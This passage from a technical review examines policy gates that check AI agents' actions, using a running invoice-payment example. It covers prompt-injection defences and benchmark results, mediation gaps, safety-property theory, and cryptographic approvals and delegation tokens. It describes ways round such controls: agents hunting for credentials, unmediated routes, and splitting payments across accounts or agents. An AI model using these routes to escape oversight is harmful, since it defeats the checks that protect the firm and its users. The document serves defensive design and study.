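| €2,400 to 0193 | Refused | **Allowed** | Refused |

In the third column, the company rule explicitly allows any payment of €1,840, so Progent never checks the local rule about accounts. The company rule doesn't cover payments of €2,400, so the local policy applies, and it has no cap. Writing the company limit as a `forbid` rule fixes both problems, so a firm that uses Progent should write its company-wide limits that way.

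Requiring every policy to allow an action avoids this problem but takes more upkeep. Each policy has to cover every tool the agent may need, so the agent can't use a new tool until every policy's owner has added it.

### Typed action contracts

Rules about a tool can go out of date when the software behind it changes. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reduces this risk by having the application itself define each action an agent may request. The definition, called a typed action contract, lists the fields and their types, the permission a user needs, the validation rules and the application's own code for carrying out the action.

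Their gate shows the model only the actions that the current user may take. If the permission check for an action produces an error, the gate hides that action. When the model proposes an action, the gate checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation the application uses for people. Sensitive workflows then wait for the user's confirmation. If a request mentions "John" and three clients have that name, the gate returns all three so the user can choose.

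The contracts need careful writing. During the evaluation, a contract without default values for some fields caused five validation failures in a row before the developers corrected it.

### Where the gate can sit

A gate inside the harness, the agent's own software, has the most context because it has access to the user's request, the tool's name and every parameter. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a framework for building agents, and runs its checks before an action, after its result and at the end of the task. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs its checks in the harness. But a gate there covers only the tool calls that pass through the harness, and it is vulnerable if the agent can edit the harness's files or settings.

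A gate can also sit in a proxy, a separate program that relays messages between the agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues tested this with OpenHands, a coding agent, by changing the addresses it sent requests to. They didn't have to modify the agent, so a firm could do the same with a product whose code it cannot inspect. But the proxy misses any tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent may include the terminal and the file editor. Their library version can cover built-in tools, but a developer has to add it to the agent's code.

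The receiving service is the best place for limits that should apply to everyone. If the bank caps payments from this account at €2,000, the cap holds for every program that uses it, including agents the firm has forgotten about. But the bank has no record of what the user asked for. When Sohail and Haider switched off their own gate, the application's ordinary checks still stopped three unauthorised actions. They let through two changes that affected the wrong client, because the user had permission to make such changes and the data was valid.

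The operating system can restrict the agent to certain files and network addresses, whichever tool it uses. This is especially useful for coding agents, because a single tool call may contain a whole program. AgentSpec's rules for code look for risky patterns in the program's text, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. The operating system checks each file or network access as it happens, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. But it cannot enforce the payment limit, because the amount and invoice number are hidden inside an encrypted connection to the bank.

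Mandl and colleagues argue that a system doesn't need to check every model output if the results are still provisional. A coding agent can edit a separate copy of the code many times and face one check before its changes join the main version, but a command that alters a live server needs a check before it runs.

Invoice 4471 needs checks in more than one place. The firm would check the account number close to the agent, where the approval record is available, and repeat the €2,000 cap at the bank. It would use the operating system to block other routes.

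### What the tests found

The published tests differ too much for a ranking, but they give some idea of the benefits and costs.

| System and test | Harm without the gate | Harm with the gate | Useful tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, 750 risky coding instructions | Agent tried to run 422 programs | Rules flagged 333 of them | Not tested | About 3 ms per check |
| AgentSpec, household robot tasks | 0% to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% | 58.6% without, 54.3% with | About 1 ms per check |
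| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | About the same | Not reported |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% | About the same | Not reported |
| Faramesh, generated requests on one computer | No comparison | No listed evasion attempt succeeded | Not tested | 2.2 ms median |
| Action contracts, 25 business scenarios | 2 harmful changes | 0 | 17 without, 23 with | About 1.5 s per action |

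Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. In their results table, it flagged 333 of 422 attempted programs, or 79%. Most of the gap comes from two categories in which the agent ran code but hadn't written the flaw that the instruction asked for, and excluding them gives 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them (about one in six) harmless, and let those run. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same 25 kinds of risk that the test covered, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would handle unfamiliar dangers. The coding test also contained no ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

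Models can write such rules too, though less well. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules had a precision of 95.56% and stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but that their recall was 70.96%. If recall has its usual meaning here, the rules missed almost three in ten hazards. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

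Progent's main results don't test its guarantee about expanding permissions, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which on its own cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. With a reviewer who checked the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer would recognise a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to examine.

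The evaluation of Progent also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

The gain also depends on the model. The main tests used GPT-4o, from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. A newer agent such as GPT-5.5, which needed no defence in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, would probably improve little on this benchmark, though the gate could still help against stronger attacks.

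The delay from deterministic checks is negligible. AgentSpec's checks take one to three milliseconds, while an average run lasted 25 seconds for the coding agent and 10 seconds for the robot. Fatmi, who works for the company behind Faramesh, measured delays of 9.6 milliseconds or less for 95% of decisions, using 256 policies on one desktop computer. Progent needs additional model calls to write and update its policies. These calls are likely to take far longer than the checks, and waiting for a person takes longer still.

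### Whether more freedom produced more failure

Gates usually reduce how much useful work an agent completes. AgentSpec lowered the robot's completion of safe tasks by about four percentage points, and Muruaga's gate and CaMeL caused larger drops. Sohail and Haider, however, conclude that more freedom "produced more failure". Their agent completed 23 of 25 tasks with all safeguards on and 17 with three of them off.

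The freer agent failed six more times in the test than the agent with safeguards. The results for each type of task imply that three of these extra failures involved ambiguous names, two involved tasks with several steps, and one involved a routine operation. With the safeguards on, the gate prompted the user to specify which John they meant. The user's answer gave the model information it didn't have, which is different from restricting its actions. A freer agent that asked the same question might have done equally well.

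The results on multi-step tasks have a similar explanation. Without the confirmation step, the agent sent all its actions in rapid succession, and every multi-step workflow failed. Sohail and Haider suggest that the pause for human review paced the agent's actions more reliably. Software that waited for each action to finish before starting the next might have achieved the same without a person.

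The gate's error messages also helped. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the gate listed the missing fields and the agent asked the user for them. Without the gate, the agent received only "Failed to create client" and needed three attempts with guessed values. Again, the application could have returned the more helpful message without restricting anything.

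The two versions also received different amounts of human help. People intervened in 8 of the 25 trials with the safeguards on and in none with them off. The researchers ran each scenario once per version, with one small model, GPT-4o-mini. They removed permission filtering, validation and confirmation together, so we can't tell from the results which of them mattered. The researchers nevertheless count their hypothesis about the effect of each layer as confirmed. The "unconstrained" agent was also still subject to the application's own permission checks.

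The experiment therefore suggests only that a gate can help an agent finish its work if it checks well-chosen conditions and returns a reason when it blocks an action. It gives no reason to expect that tighter limits generally make agents more useful.

### Paths that miss the gate

These guarantees apply only to actions that reach the gate. It is difficult to prove that every action does, a property called complete mediation, because a test can cover only the routes that someone has thought of. Fatmi tried five kinds of evasion against Faramesh, most of them 10,000 times or more, and reports that none succeeded. He also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by his definition means that about seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid permission. This conflicts with the other result. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but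 the gate should have stopped those too. A route that nobody had connected to the test would not appear in either figure.

The usual response is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* describes a version for agents that move money or change important records. The developer removes every tool that can change an outside system and gives the agent a single tool for submitting structured proposals. Separate software holds the credentials and checks each proposal against fixed limits, which the agent cannot read or change. In one example, an AI agent may quote for insurance on properties worth up to £10 million. When it proposes a quote for a £15 million property, the software rejects the proposal and passes the case to a senior underwriter.

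This makes mediation a much smaller problem, because the firm no longer has to put a gate on every route to the bank, as long as it protects the credentials the bank accepts. The payment assistant might still reach the bank's website through a browser or a command line, but it could not log in.

The firm has to find every credential the agent could use, because a saved browser session or a colleague's key on the same computer would be enough to reopen a route. Agents do sometimes look for credentials, as one in Anthropic's incident log did when it searched configuration files after an authentication error. Some harmful actions need no credentials, such as deleting files in the agent's own workspace or sending data to a public website, so the firm has to rely on the operating system's restrictions for those.

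Moving the credentials also means that a flaw in the software holding them could expose every account it can use, so Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse is especially important here. The Stack Overflow article describes more ordinary drawbacks. Someone has to write, review and update the limits, every consequential action takes longer, and badly chosen thresholds either send staff too many cases or hide the ones they should examine. The article describes the arrangement as excessive for a low-risk assistant that mainly looks things up.

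## Limits across a sequence of actions, and what no gate can enforce

A gate that checks each payment separately cannot enforce the firm's limit of €5,000 per supplier per day. Suppose the user has approved three invoices from one supplier. The assistant pays €1,840 in the morning and €1,900 at noon, then proposes €1,400 in the afternoon. Each payment is below the €2,000 cap, but the third would bring the day's total to €5,140, so the gate must refuse it, which requires a record of the first two.

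### A counter for the daily limit

For each supplier *k* and day *w*, the gate keeps a number *s*<sub>k,w</sub>, the amount it has already let through. The number starts at zero. When the agent proposes to pay an amount *v*, the gate tests whether

*s*<sub>k,w</sub> + *v* ≤ 5000.

If so, it allows the payment and updates the counter:

*s*<sub>k,w</sub> ← *s*<sub>k,w</sub> + *v*.

If not, it refuses the payment and leaves the counter alone.

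| Proposed payment | Counter before | Total if paid | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,840 | €0 | €1,840 | Allow | €1,840 |
| €1,900 | €1,840 | €3,740 | Allow | €3,740 |
| €1,400 | €3,740 | €5,140 | Refuse | €3,740 |

Because a refused payment doesn't count, the agent could still pay this supplier up to €1,260 that day.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses almost the same rule as a running example. Each day has its own counter, so nobody has to reset anything at midnight, but the agent could pay a supplier €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could write the date itself could start a new counter at will. The test also assumes that the gate handles one payment at a time, so simultaneous requests need extra care.

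### Safety properties

Computer scientists call a rule like the daily limit a safety property, which means that any violation shows up within a finite sequence of events and nothing that happens later can repair it. Once €5,140 has gone out, the limit for that day stays broken whatever the agent does afterwards.

Formally, a policy *P* is the set of acceptable sequences of actions. The sequences are infinite because an agent has no fixed last step. *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. In the example, the bad prefix is the three payments. By contrast, "the agent eventually files a receipt for every payment" has no bad prefix, because the agent might still file a missing receipt, however long it has been missing.

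Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that safety properties are the only policies an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break the policy. Anderson's reference monitor is one example, and firewalls are another. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in a different run, which restricts the policy in three ways:

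- The policy must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will redeem it.
- An unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Agent gates usually let the agent continue after a refusal, but Schneider argues that this doesn't widen the range of enforceable policies.

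His simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second. Muruaga's ban on reading confidential files and sending external messages in the same session is a rule of this kind.

Limits on information flow fail the first condition. A secret has leaked into an email if the email would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. It can enforce only a stricter rule, such as the ban on all sending after a read, which also blocks harmless messages.

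Some safety properties are unenforceable as well. "Pay invoice 4471 by Friday" is a safety property, because a violation is evident once Friday has passed. But a gate can only block actions. It could block every wrong payment for the invoice and still leave the supplier unpaid at the deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a guarantee that nobody will wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource.

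### Which policies a gate can enforce exactly

A later paper, *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), describes more powerful monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts and insert other actions on its behalf. Because an edit automaton can hold an action back and release it later, it can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

A gate in front of a bank transfer has less power, because it decides before the transfer happens and cannot undo it afterwards. Ray works out what such a gate can achieve under two requirements. The gate must be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that if everything the agent proposes complies with the policy, the gate lets it all through unchanged. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a gate can be sound by refusing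 everything or transparent by allowing everything.

Ray's first theorem states when a gate can meet both. A gate that receives correct answers to the factual questions in its rules can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell acceptable histories from unacceptable ones.

For the formal version, let Π be the fixed set of yes-or-no facts supplied to the gate, and let *T* be the kinds of test it may apply to names and numbers. Good(*P*) is the set of finite histories that contain no bad prefix of *P*. RA[*T*; Π] is the class of sets that a deterministic register automaton can recognise with those tests and facts. This automaton has a finite number of control states, a fixed number of registers for storing names, and counters such as *s*<sub>k,w</sub>. A deterministic gate of the same type can enforce a nonempty policy *P* if and only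 if

*P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

One direction of the proof builds a gate that runs the automaton on the actions that have taken effect so far, and refuses a new action exactly when adding it would make the automaton reject the history. The daily counter works this way. The gate is sound because the history always stays acceptable. A compliant sequence contains no bad prefix, so the gate never refuses any of its actions and is therefore transparent.

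For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent but *P* is not a safety property. Then some sequence *x* breaks the policy even though every finite beginning of *x* can be extended to an acceptable sequence. If the agent proposes *x* one action at a time, then at each step the gate has the same information as it would in an acceptable sequence with the same beginning, so by transparency it must allow the action. It therefore allows all of *x*, which contradicts soundness, so *P* must be a safety property. The gate also provides the automaton, which accepts a finite history exactly when the gate allows every action in it. Transparency ensures that the automaton accepts all of Good(*P*), and soundness ensures that it accepts nothing else.

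The published proof has a small gap here. Ray defines a sound gate as one that never lets a bad prefix take effect. But *x* has no bad prefix, so a gate that allowed all of it would still count as sound. The argument works if soundness also requires every endless sequence of actions the gate allows to satisfy the policy, which seems to be what Ray intends.

*P* must be a safety property even if the gate's decisions are partly random, and allowing the gate to replace one action with another does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Soundness covers every possible series of proposals, so it holds however the agent reacts to a refusal.

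The assumption that the facts are correct is strong. The daily counter needs only an amount, a name and a date, but a rule about confidential documents may depend on a classifier that sometimes mislabels them.

### A payment that must be confirmed

Suppose the firm wants every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation, such as an entry in its accounts. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and refusing later actions can't fix that. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed the payment, so the gate isn't transparent. Ray uses this policy to show that gates can enforce strictly less than edit automata.

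An edit automaton would hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then release both. If the agent never proposes it, the payment is not sent. A firm could build this with a queue of outgoing transfers, but only if a payment can wait. The queue would not work if the confirmation had to quote a transaction number that the bank issues after paying.

The firm could instead forbid any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This similar rule is a safety property, and the gate has to remember only whether a confirmation is outstanding. At most one payment can then remain unconfirmed. Schneider reaches a similar compromise in an example about online selling. After a customer pays, the monitor blocks every action by the seller except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

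### Checking the rules in advance

A firm would also want to check a policy for mistakes before using it. One basic check is whether a rule can ever block an action, since a limit with a mistyped condition might never apply. Ray proves that for some policy languages no program can answer this question in every case.

The proof concerns policies with two counters that can go up or down and that the gate can test for zero. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions, together called a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation. A policy could therefore run a program, one instruction per agent action, and declare a violation if the program halts. A method that could always determine whether such a policy can be violated could also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The gate could still enforce the policy, because it has to carry out only one instruction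 at a time.

Caps and revocation avoid the problem. Ray describes a class of policies in which counters only go up, the gate compares them only with fixed numbers, and each supplier's counter is independent of the others. Two simplifications let a checker analyse these policies. Every total above €5,000 has the same consequence, so if amounts are in whole euros, the checker can treat them all as €5,001. One supplier's total never affects another's, so if any supplier could exceed the limit, a history with that supplier alone would show it, and the checker has to examine only one supplier.

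The remaining problem is a finite search in the complexity class PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, though it may still take a very long time. The class of policies also includes rate limits, a requirement to log in before getting access, and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission", which only requires the gate to record whether the user has withdrawn it.

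Refunds can easily take a firm's policy outside this class. If a refund reduces the day's total, the counter can go down, which the class excludes. The class also excludes a rule that refunds may not exceed payments, because that rule compares two counters. Some such policies can still be analysed, because the impossibility proof needs two decreasing counters with no upper limit. A real system could bound them, although the search might then be too large to finish. For a daily cap, it is simpler to count payments and ignore refunds.

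### Scoring recent behaviour

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate, ACP, that counts how often an agent does something instead of how much it spends. ACP gives each request a risk score based on the type of action and the sensitivity of the resource, then adds points for recent behaviour. It approves requests that score 39 or less, refuses those that score 70 or more, and sends the rest to a person. After three refusals, it blocks all of the agent's requests for a cooldown period.

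In the main test, one agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each with a base score of 35. A version of the gate without memory approved all 500, while ACP approved only the first two. ACP added 15 points for repetition from the third request onward, and it sent the third through tenth requests to a person. From the eleventh, it added another 20 points for the high rate and refused three requests. The cooldown then blocked the remaining 487.

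The comparison shows why memory matters, but the result follows from the design, because a deterministic gate without memory has to treat 500 identical requests alike. The test also labeled no requests as harmful, so it does not measure how many of the 498 interventions would have been justified.

ACP's counts would not enforce the firm's daily limit either. The repetition rule covers only the last five minutes and the rate rule the last minute, so three payments spread over a working day would add no points. But if an agent made three €10 payments to the same supplier within five minutes, the third would go to a person. These counts could supplement a limit in euros but not replace it.

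Fernandez also found that memory can cause false refusals. In a test of an earlier version of ACP, an agent read public data 11 times within a minute and then requested one sensitive transfer. The transfer would normally have scored 50 and gone to a person, but the unrelated reads raised its score to 70, so ACP refused it. The revised version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, action type and resource. With this change, the transfer scored 50 again, and ACP still refused repeated requests for the same resource.

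Separate counts let an agent avoid the repetition rule by varying its requests. In a test of replayed requests, ten that each named a slightly different resource never triggered the rule. All ten went to a person, but only because their basic score was already 55. Similar requests with a basic score of 35 would presumably have gone through without human review.

Storing the history takes more time than making the decision. A decision takes less than a microsecond, and in a stress test ACP handled about 376,000 requests per second with its records in the program's own memory. With the records in a separate database, which several gates could share, the rate fell to about 4,200.

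### Tracing what influenced an action

A counter records how much has happened, but sometimes a gate also needs a record of what led to an action. CaMeL tracks this for the values in a plan fixed in advance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that tracks it for agents that choose their steps as they go.

FORGE keeps a graph of events, including messages, tool calls and tool results. It draws a link from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. For example, a firm could write:

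```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(p) :- Payment(p), NewPayee(p), Tainted(p).
```

The first line marks every untrusted document as tainted. The second passes the mark on to anything that depends on a tainted event, through any number of steps. The third blocks any tainted payment to a new payee.

When the agent proposes an action, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything that led to it, adds facts about the action and the user's identity, and runs the rules. If any rule denies the action, it doesn't run, even if another rule allows it. Because the rules are written in Datalog and the set of facts is finite, the check always finishes, although analysing such rules in advance may still be incomplete. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are accurate. A missing link in the graph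 would hide a fraudulent email's influence, while an unnecessary link can only cause extra refusals under a rule like this.

Extra refusals are common because FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on every message in its input. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, all its later output counts as tainted, even if the email had no effect on it. This rule is the stricter substitute for an information-flow policy that Schneider's result makes necessary.

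Palumbo and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, show the drawback. Every version in the table also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. Each version ran five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the table, an attack counts as a failure if FORGE blocked every tool call the attacker wanted. The benchmark's own scoring counts some of these blocked attempts as successes, which gives FORGE's two policies attack success rates of 0.9% and 0.6%.

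| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, checking where individual values came from | 0.2% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, refusing consequential actions after any untrusted input | 0.3% | 33.2% |

The strictest policy lost almost half of the tasks that FORGE's other policy completed and stopped no more attacks. Selecting tools in advance looks competitive with FORGE's better policy, which prevented 2.9 percentage points more of the attacks but completed 10.9 points less of the useful work. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a payment agent but not for one that books meeting rooms. The few attacks that still succeeded against FORGE involved the agent's final written answer, which this version of the gate did not check.

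FORGE did better on rules about procedure. In a system of cooperating agents that study drug side effects, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before using a US government database. When the rule was only in the prompts, the agents made 40 unapproved queries over 15 runs. FORGE blocked all such queries and returned the reason, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

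In a simulated airline service desk, FORGE raised the average success rate of three recent models from 74.7% to 81.5%. Most of the gain came from GPT-5.2, whose rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell slightly. In shop tasks, where the models already did well, the average rose by only about one percentage point. As in Sohail and Haider's experiment, the refusals included an explanation that the agent could use to correct itself.

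### Harm spread over accounts and agents

A counter limits only the total of the actions it groups together. If the firm counts by supplier, a fraudster registered under three names can receive €15,000 a day. Even under one name, a fraudster can receive €100,000 over 20 days without exceeding the €5,000 daily limit. The firm can add a monthly cap and a daily cap across all suppliers. Both use counters that only go up, so they remain easy to enforce and analyse, but the company-wide cap will also block legitimate payments on a busy day.

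Several agents can divide an action among themselves in the same way. When Fernandez had a group of agents make similar requests for one shared resource, ACP approved two requests from each agent, so 100 agents would obtain 200 approvals. ACP keeps each agent's history separate so that one agent's behaviour doesn't count against another. Fernandez checked this separation in a formal model of two agents, across about 4.3 billion states, and found no violation. The separation also prevents ACP from detecting that agents are working together, which the specification leaves to other software.

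If all the agents pay from one bank account, a limit at the bank applies to their combined payments. FORGE can also trace one agent's influence on another if their messages pass through software it monitors. It does not record messages sent over a raw network connection, so a payment prompted by such a message would appear unrelated to the agent that sent the message.

More memory would not help a gate enforce a rule that depends on facts nobody has recorded. A limit of €5,000 per owner is a safety property, and a gate could enforce it with the same counter as before. But if the three suppliers have different names and bank accounts, and the firm does not know that one person owns them all, the gate will keep three separate totals and allow the payments.

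## Binding an approval cryptographically to one exact action

The gate that approves a payment and the service that carries it out may run on different computers, perhaps at different companies. When the service receives a request to pay €1,840 to the account ending 0193, it must check that the gate approved this payment and that nobody changed the request on the way. Two standard cryptographic tools make this check possible.

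Faramesh identifies an action by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action's text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash, and it is not feasible to find two different texts with the same one.

A digital signature is a value that a person or program computes from a text using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text, but cannot use the public key to sign another text.

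### A signed approval for invoice 4471

By Wednesday, the agent has filled in the fields that the user left open. It will pay on Thursday 8 October 2026, with the reference "Invoice 4471". The gate's software writes the finished action in canonical form, here with the account number shortened:

```
{"account":"...0193","amount_cents":184000,"currency":"EUR",
 "date":"2026-10-08","invoice":"4471","reference":"Invoice 4471"}
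```

Call this text *a* and its hash *H*(*a*). The gate then creates an approval *m* with five fields:

- **Action hash:** *H*(*a*), which identifies the exact payment.
- **Limits:** conditions on anything the action leaves open, such as a bank charge of at most €1.
- **Expiry:** Thursday, 17:00.
- **Intended recipient:** the firm's payment service.
- **One-time number:** a random number that appears in no other approval.

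Finally, the gate signs all five fields together with its private key *sk*, which gives the signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*).

The payment service receives an action *a*′, the approval *m* and the signature *σ*. It checks *σ* with the gate's public key, computes *H*(*a*′) and checks that it equals *H*(*a*). It also checks the expiry, the recipient and the limits, and confirms that it has not already accepted the one-time number. If any check fails, it refuses the payment.

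| Change | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The amount becomes €18,400 | Hash |
| The payee account becomes 7742 | Hash |
| The payment date becomes Monday | Hash |
| The agent submits the unaltered payment on Friday | Expiry |
| An attacker changes the payee and puts the new hash in the approval | Signature |
| An attacker extends the expiry to next month | Signature |
| The agent sends the approval to a different payment service | Intended recipient |
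| An attacker signs a new approval with another key | Signature |

An attacker who wants to redirect the payment therefore has to obtain the gate's private key or get the gate to approve the wrong account.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

An agent that held the gate's key could approve its own payments. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, runs the agent in a process with no access to signing keys. The agent sends each tool call to a separate signer, which returns allow, flag, ask or deny. If a person has to answer, the signer records the request and the reply. The signer sets the time and one-time number of every message, so a compromised agent can't backdate one. It signs a message only if the named sender is the agent making the request.

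Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, proposes a similar separation for cryptocurrency payments, which nobody can reverse once the network has finalised them. His survey found policy controls in nearly all of the mature systems it examined, but typically no common way for one system to prove to another that a policy check had taken place. He suggests a signed Policy Decision Record for this purpose:

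1. The agent writes down the user's goal and its constraints in a standard format and sends them to a policy engine.
2. The engine tests them against its rules, such as spending limits and lists of permitted recipients.
3. If the engine approves, it signs a record that contains the hash of the intent, the user's account, the intended signing service and an expiry time. It can also add tighter limits, such as an earlier deadline.
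4. The agent passes the intent and the record to the signing service, which holds the key to the user's money.
5. The service verifies the engine's signature, checks that the record is addressed to it and has not expired, and recomputes the hash. It then enforces any tighter limits and, if everything passes, creates and submits the transaction.

Recomputing the hash prevents what Algithami calls "PDR swapping", in which an agent gets approval for a harmless intent and then presents a different one. Even a compromised agent can do only what the policy engine and the signing service both permit.

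The scheme also needs a check that the decision was an approval. A Policy Decision Record has a decision field, which can be "approve" or "reject", but the published list of checks doesn't include reading it. If an engine also signed its rejections, perhaps for an audit, a service that performed only the listed checks would accept a signed rejection as permission.

The hash in Algithami's scheme also covers less than the one for invoice 4471. It covers the goal and its constraints, and the service works out the transaction afterwards. This is useful for currency exchange, where the user cares about the minimum return and not the route. But for a supplier payment, the hash should cover the finished transfer, since Wu and colleagues require the gate to examine an action with every parameter filled in. The scheme is still a proposal, with a two-year plan for building and standardising it and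 no test results.

### Several steps under one signature

Signing each action separately is slow if a person has to do it. In Weng and colleagues' system, staff sign once for a fixed sequence of instructions. For a monthly payment run, the sequence might be to match the invoice with the order, pay the invoice, and record the payment in the accounts.

Each instruction contains the hash of the next one, and the signed header links to the first. If an attacker changes the payment instruction, its hash no longer matches the one in the instruction before it. Swapping two instructions breaks the chain in the same way. The single signature therefore protects every instruction and their order, but changing a later step requires a new signature.

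The chain cannot guarantee that the agent will complete every step. Under the formal definition that Weng and colleagues use, any unbroken run of steps from the start of a signed sequence counts as authentic, so the agent could send the payment and never make the accounts entry. A gate has the same limit, so it cannot guarantee that a confirmation will follow a payment.

When nobody knows the sequence of actions in advance, signed receipts can link the steps. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each successful action produces a signed receipt, and the policy for a later action can require that receipt. A user who wants to pay only after the goods arrive could have the warehouse sign a delivery receipt and make the payment policy require it.

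### Tokens that holders can only narrow

An approval for one exact payment is too rigid for an assistant that pays hundreds of invoices or passes work to other agents. A capability token can instead grant reusable permission, such as to make payments of up to €2,000. The assistant should be able to give a sub-agent a narrower version of its token without asking the issuer each time, and the sub-agent should not be able to widen it.

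Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers published in 2014, achieve this with a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. Suppose the payment service has a secret key *K*. It creates a token and adds a limit on the amount:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, token number)

*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "amount ≤ €2,000")

HMAC is a common keyed hash, and its first input is the key. The service gives the assistant the token number, the restriction and *s*<sub>1</sub>, but not *s*<sub>0</sub>. Before passing the token to a sub-agent, the assistant adds a restriction of its own:

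*s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "payee account = 0193")

The sub-agent receives the token number, both restrictions and *s*<sub>2</sub>. When the sub-agent requests a payment, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*<sub>2</sub>. It then checks that the payment meets every restriction.

The sub-agent can add "invoice = 4471" by using *s*<sub>2</sub> as the key for another step. It cannot remove the payee restriction, because that would require *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it cannot compute from *s*<sub>2</sub>. Adding "amount ≤ €3,000" would not raise the limit, because the earlier limit of €2,000 still applies.

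The assistant keeps its own, wider token, so this protects the firm from the sub-agent but not from the assistant. Anyone who copies a basic token can use it within its restrictions. Because checking a token requires *K*, an outside auditor cannot verify it independently, whereas they could verify a digital signature.

### Delegation chains and changed tools

Delegation can also use signatures, which outsiders can verify. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives each agent a certificate that names its model, tools and limits. Whoever delegates to the agent signs the certificate. A person can delegate to an agent and that agent to a sub-agent, but an agent can't delegate to a person. The certificates form a chain leading back to an authority that the verifier trusts.

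Suppose a finance manager has certified the payment assistant, and the assistant has certified a sub-agent. When the sub-agent requests the credential for the payment service, a verifier checks the request in four phases:

1. **Chain integrity.** The chain must start with a trusted authority, and every certificate needs a valid signature from the one above it. A sub-agent's limits may not exceed its parent's. It may use only models on its parent's list, and the number of further delegations allowed must shrink at each step, so the chain cannot continue forever.
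2. **Capability binding.** The verifier hashes the sub-agent's current tools and compares the result with the hash in its certificate.
3. **Trust limits.** The credential may not be more sensitive than the sub-agent's certificate allows. Zhou reserves the most sensitive credentials for people.
4. **Revocation.** The verifier checks that nobody has withdrawn the certificate.

The tool hash is the main addition Zhou's scheme makes to ordinary certificates. It covers each tool's identifier, version, permissions and code. If the payment assistant, which can look up invoices and make payments, acquires a `Refund` tool, the hash changes and the assistant loses access to its credentials until someone authorises the new set of tools. Ordinary conversation and memory don't affect the hash, so the assistant can keep working on new invoices with the same certificate.

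For tools whose code is secret, the hash covers only the public description (the name, version and request format), so a supplier could change what such a tool does without changing the hash. The check also relies on an accurate list of current tools, which must come from software that the agent cannot influence. Even harmless code updates require a new certificate, which could mean a lot of administrative work for a firm whose tools change every week.

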